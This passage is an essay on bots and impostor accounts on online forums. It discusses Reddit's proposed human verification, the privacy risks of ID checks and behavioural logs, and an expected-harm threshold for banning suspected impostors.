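Hawk (2026), in *Are We All Going Bots\*\*t Crazy?*, describes a similar strain from the perspective of Discourse, which makes forum software. Readers now spend effort deciding whether a writer can think before they consider what the post says, and confident, polished answers crowd out more accurate ones from less polished writers. Timing, shared pages and login records still expose many accounts, so Hawk's conclusion that "None of the old signals work anymore" is too strong. It is closer to the truth for the signals an ordinary member can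 see, such as fluent prose and a helpful manner.

Digg, an old rival of Reddit that had recently relaunched, shut down in March 2026 after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Engadget attributes the closure to bot-driven spam. The problem was volume, and neither article mentions impersonation of trusted members. A relaunched site may be unusually vulnerable because it has few long-standing accounts to compare newcomers with and few experienced volunteers to do it. Digg's closure alone can't show how many other forums face the same danger.

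### Verification without names

Huffman discussed verification on the TBPN podcast five days before the announcement, according to Lakhani's *Reddit Wants to Verify You Are Human. Its Users May Not Cooperate* (2026). He described Face ID and Touch ID as the most lightweight method. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit with him, replied on X that something had to be done about fake content but that he did not know how to "sell face-scanning to redditors", according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). After the policy appeared, many users said they would leave if Reddit ever made ID checks mandatory, whatever technical safeguards it offered.

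With Face ID, the phone does the matching and Reddit receives only the result, so the check is less intrusive than it sounds. The other methods carry more risk. Huffman promised that no system would reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or a user's Reddit name and activity to the company doing the check. If that separation holds, neither side alone can connect a passport to a post about an illness or an abusive partner. Users can't inspect the separation, so they have to trust it. They may also have no choice, since laws in some places require ID to check users' ages, a purpose unrelated to bots.

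Reddit can learn a lot about people without their names. In October, Huffman told a user who asked about advertising that Reddit targets ads by the communities people visit and that "we don't know your name or real world identity". McKay points out that Reddit shares targeting data with paying partners unless users opt out, and that the advertising industry is good at combining such data into profiles. A login requirement would link more of what people read to an account.

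The same behavioural record would help detect account takeovers. If a member has read the site on one phone every evening for six years, a new device that goes straight to the moderator tools at 3 a.m. is a strong warning sign, and spotting it requires no passport or eye scan. But the record also makes the member easier to identify. Forums could keep part of the benefit at less risk by storing only a summary, such as the devices an account normally uses, and deleting the detailed log after a few weeks. They could also restrict access to logs, as Wikipedia does by letting CheckUsers examine them only after somebody has presented evidence about behaviour.

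Members who most need anonymity may also be the most likely to face a check. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may use a new account, a borrowed computer and software that conceals their location, all of which can look suspicious to a platform. An ID request is also riskier for that person than for an impostor.

### Wrongful bans and missed impostors

Let p be the probability that an account is an impostor's, M the harm of leaving an impostor alone and W the harm of acting against an honest member. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

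p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + M)

If permanently banning a long-standing member by mistake does half as much harm as missing an impostor, a moderator should be at least 33% sure the account is an impostor before banning it. If mistakenly locking the account for an hour does a hundredth as much harm as missing an impostor, 1% is enough. These numbers are only illustrations. A moderator could defend a much higher threshold for a permanent ban, since this calculation treats harm to a scammer's victims and harm to an innocent member as interchangeable.

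Reddit's human check takes seconds for somebody with a recent phone but may be impossible for somebody on a library computer, and failing it can lead to restrictions on the account. W therefore varies from person to person. A check can have the same effect as a wrongful ban. One Reddit user said that Instagram had mistaken her account for an automated one, and that she had sent videos of herself but had neither recovered the account nor reached a human who would hear an appeal.

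Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. If a system wrongly challenged one in 10,000 of them, Huffman could truthfully call that rare, but it would affect about 12,000 people. If 5% of those people could not complete the check, about 600 would be restricted by mistake.

Missed impostors are harder to count than wrongful bans, because a successful impostor goes unnoticed, while a wrongly banned member may complain or just leave. The harm an impostor does also depends on what the account can do. An impostor with a moderator's account can empty wallets within minutes, so a forum has good reason to require moderators to register a passkey and pass a fresh check before a mass ban, even if it asks nothing of ordinary members. Moderators are few, they have accepted a public role, and a colleague can usually vouch for one who loses a phone. The passkey need not reveal their names.
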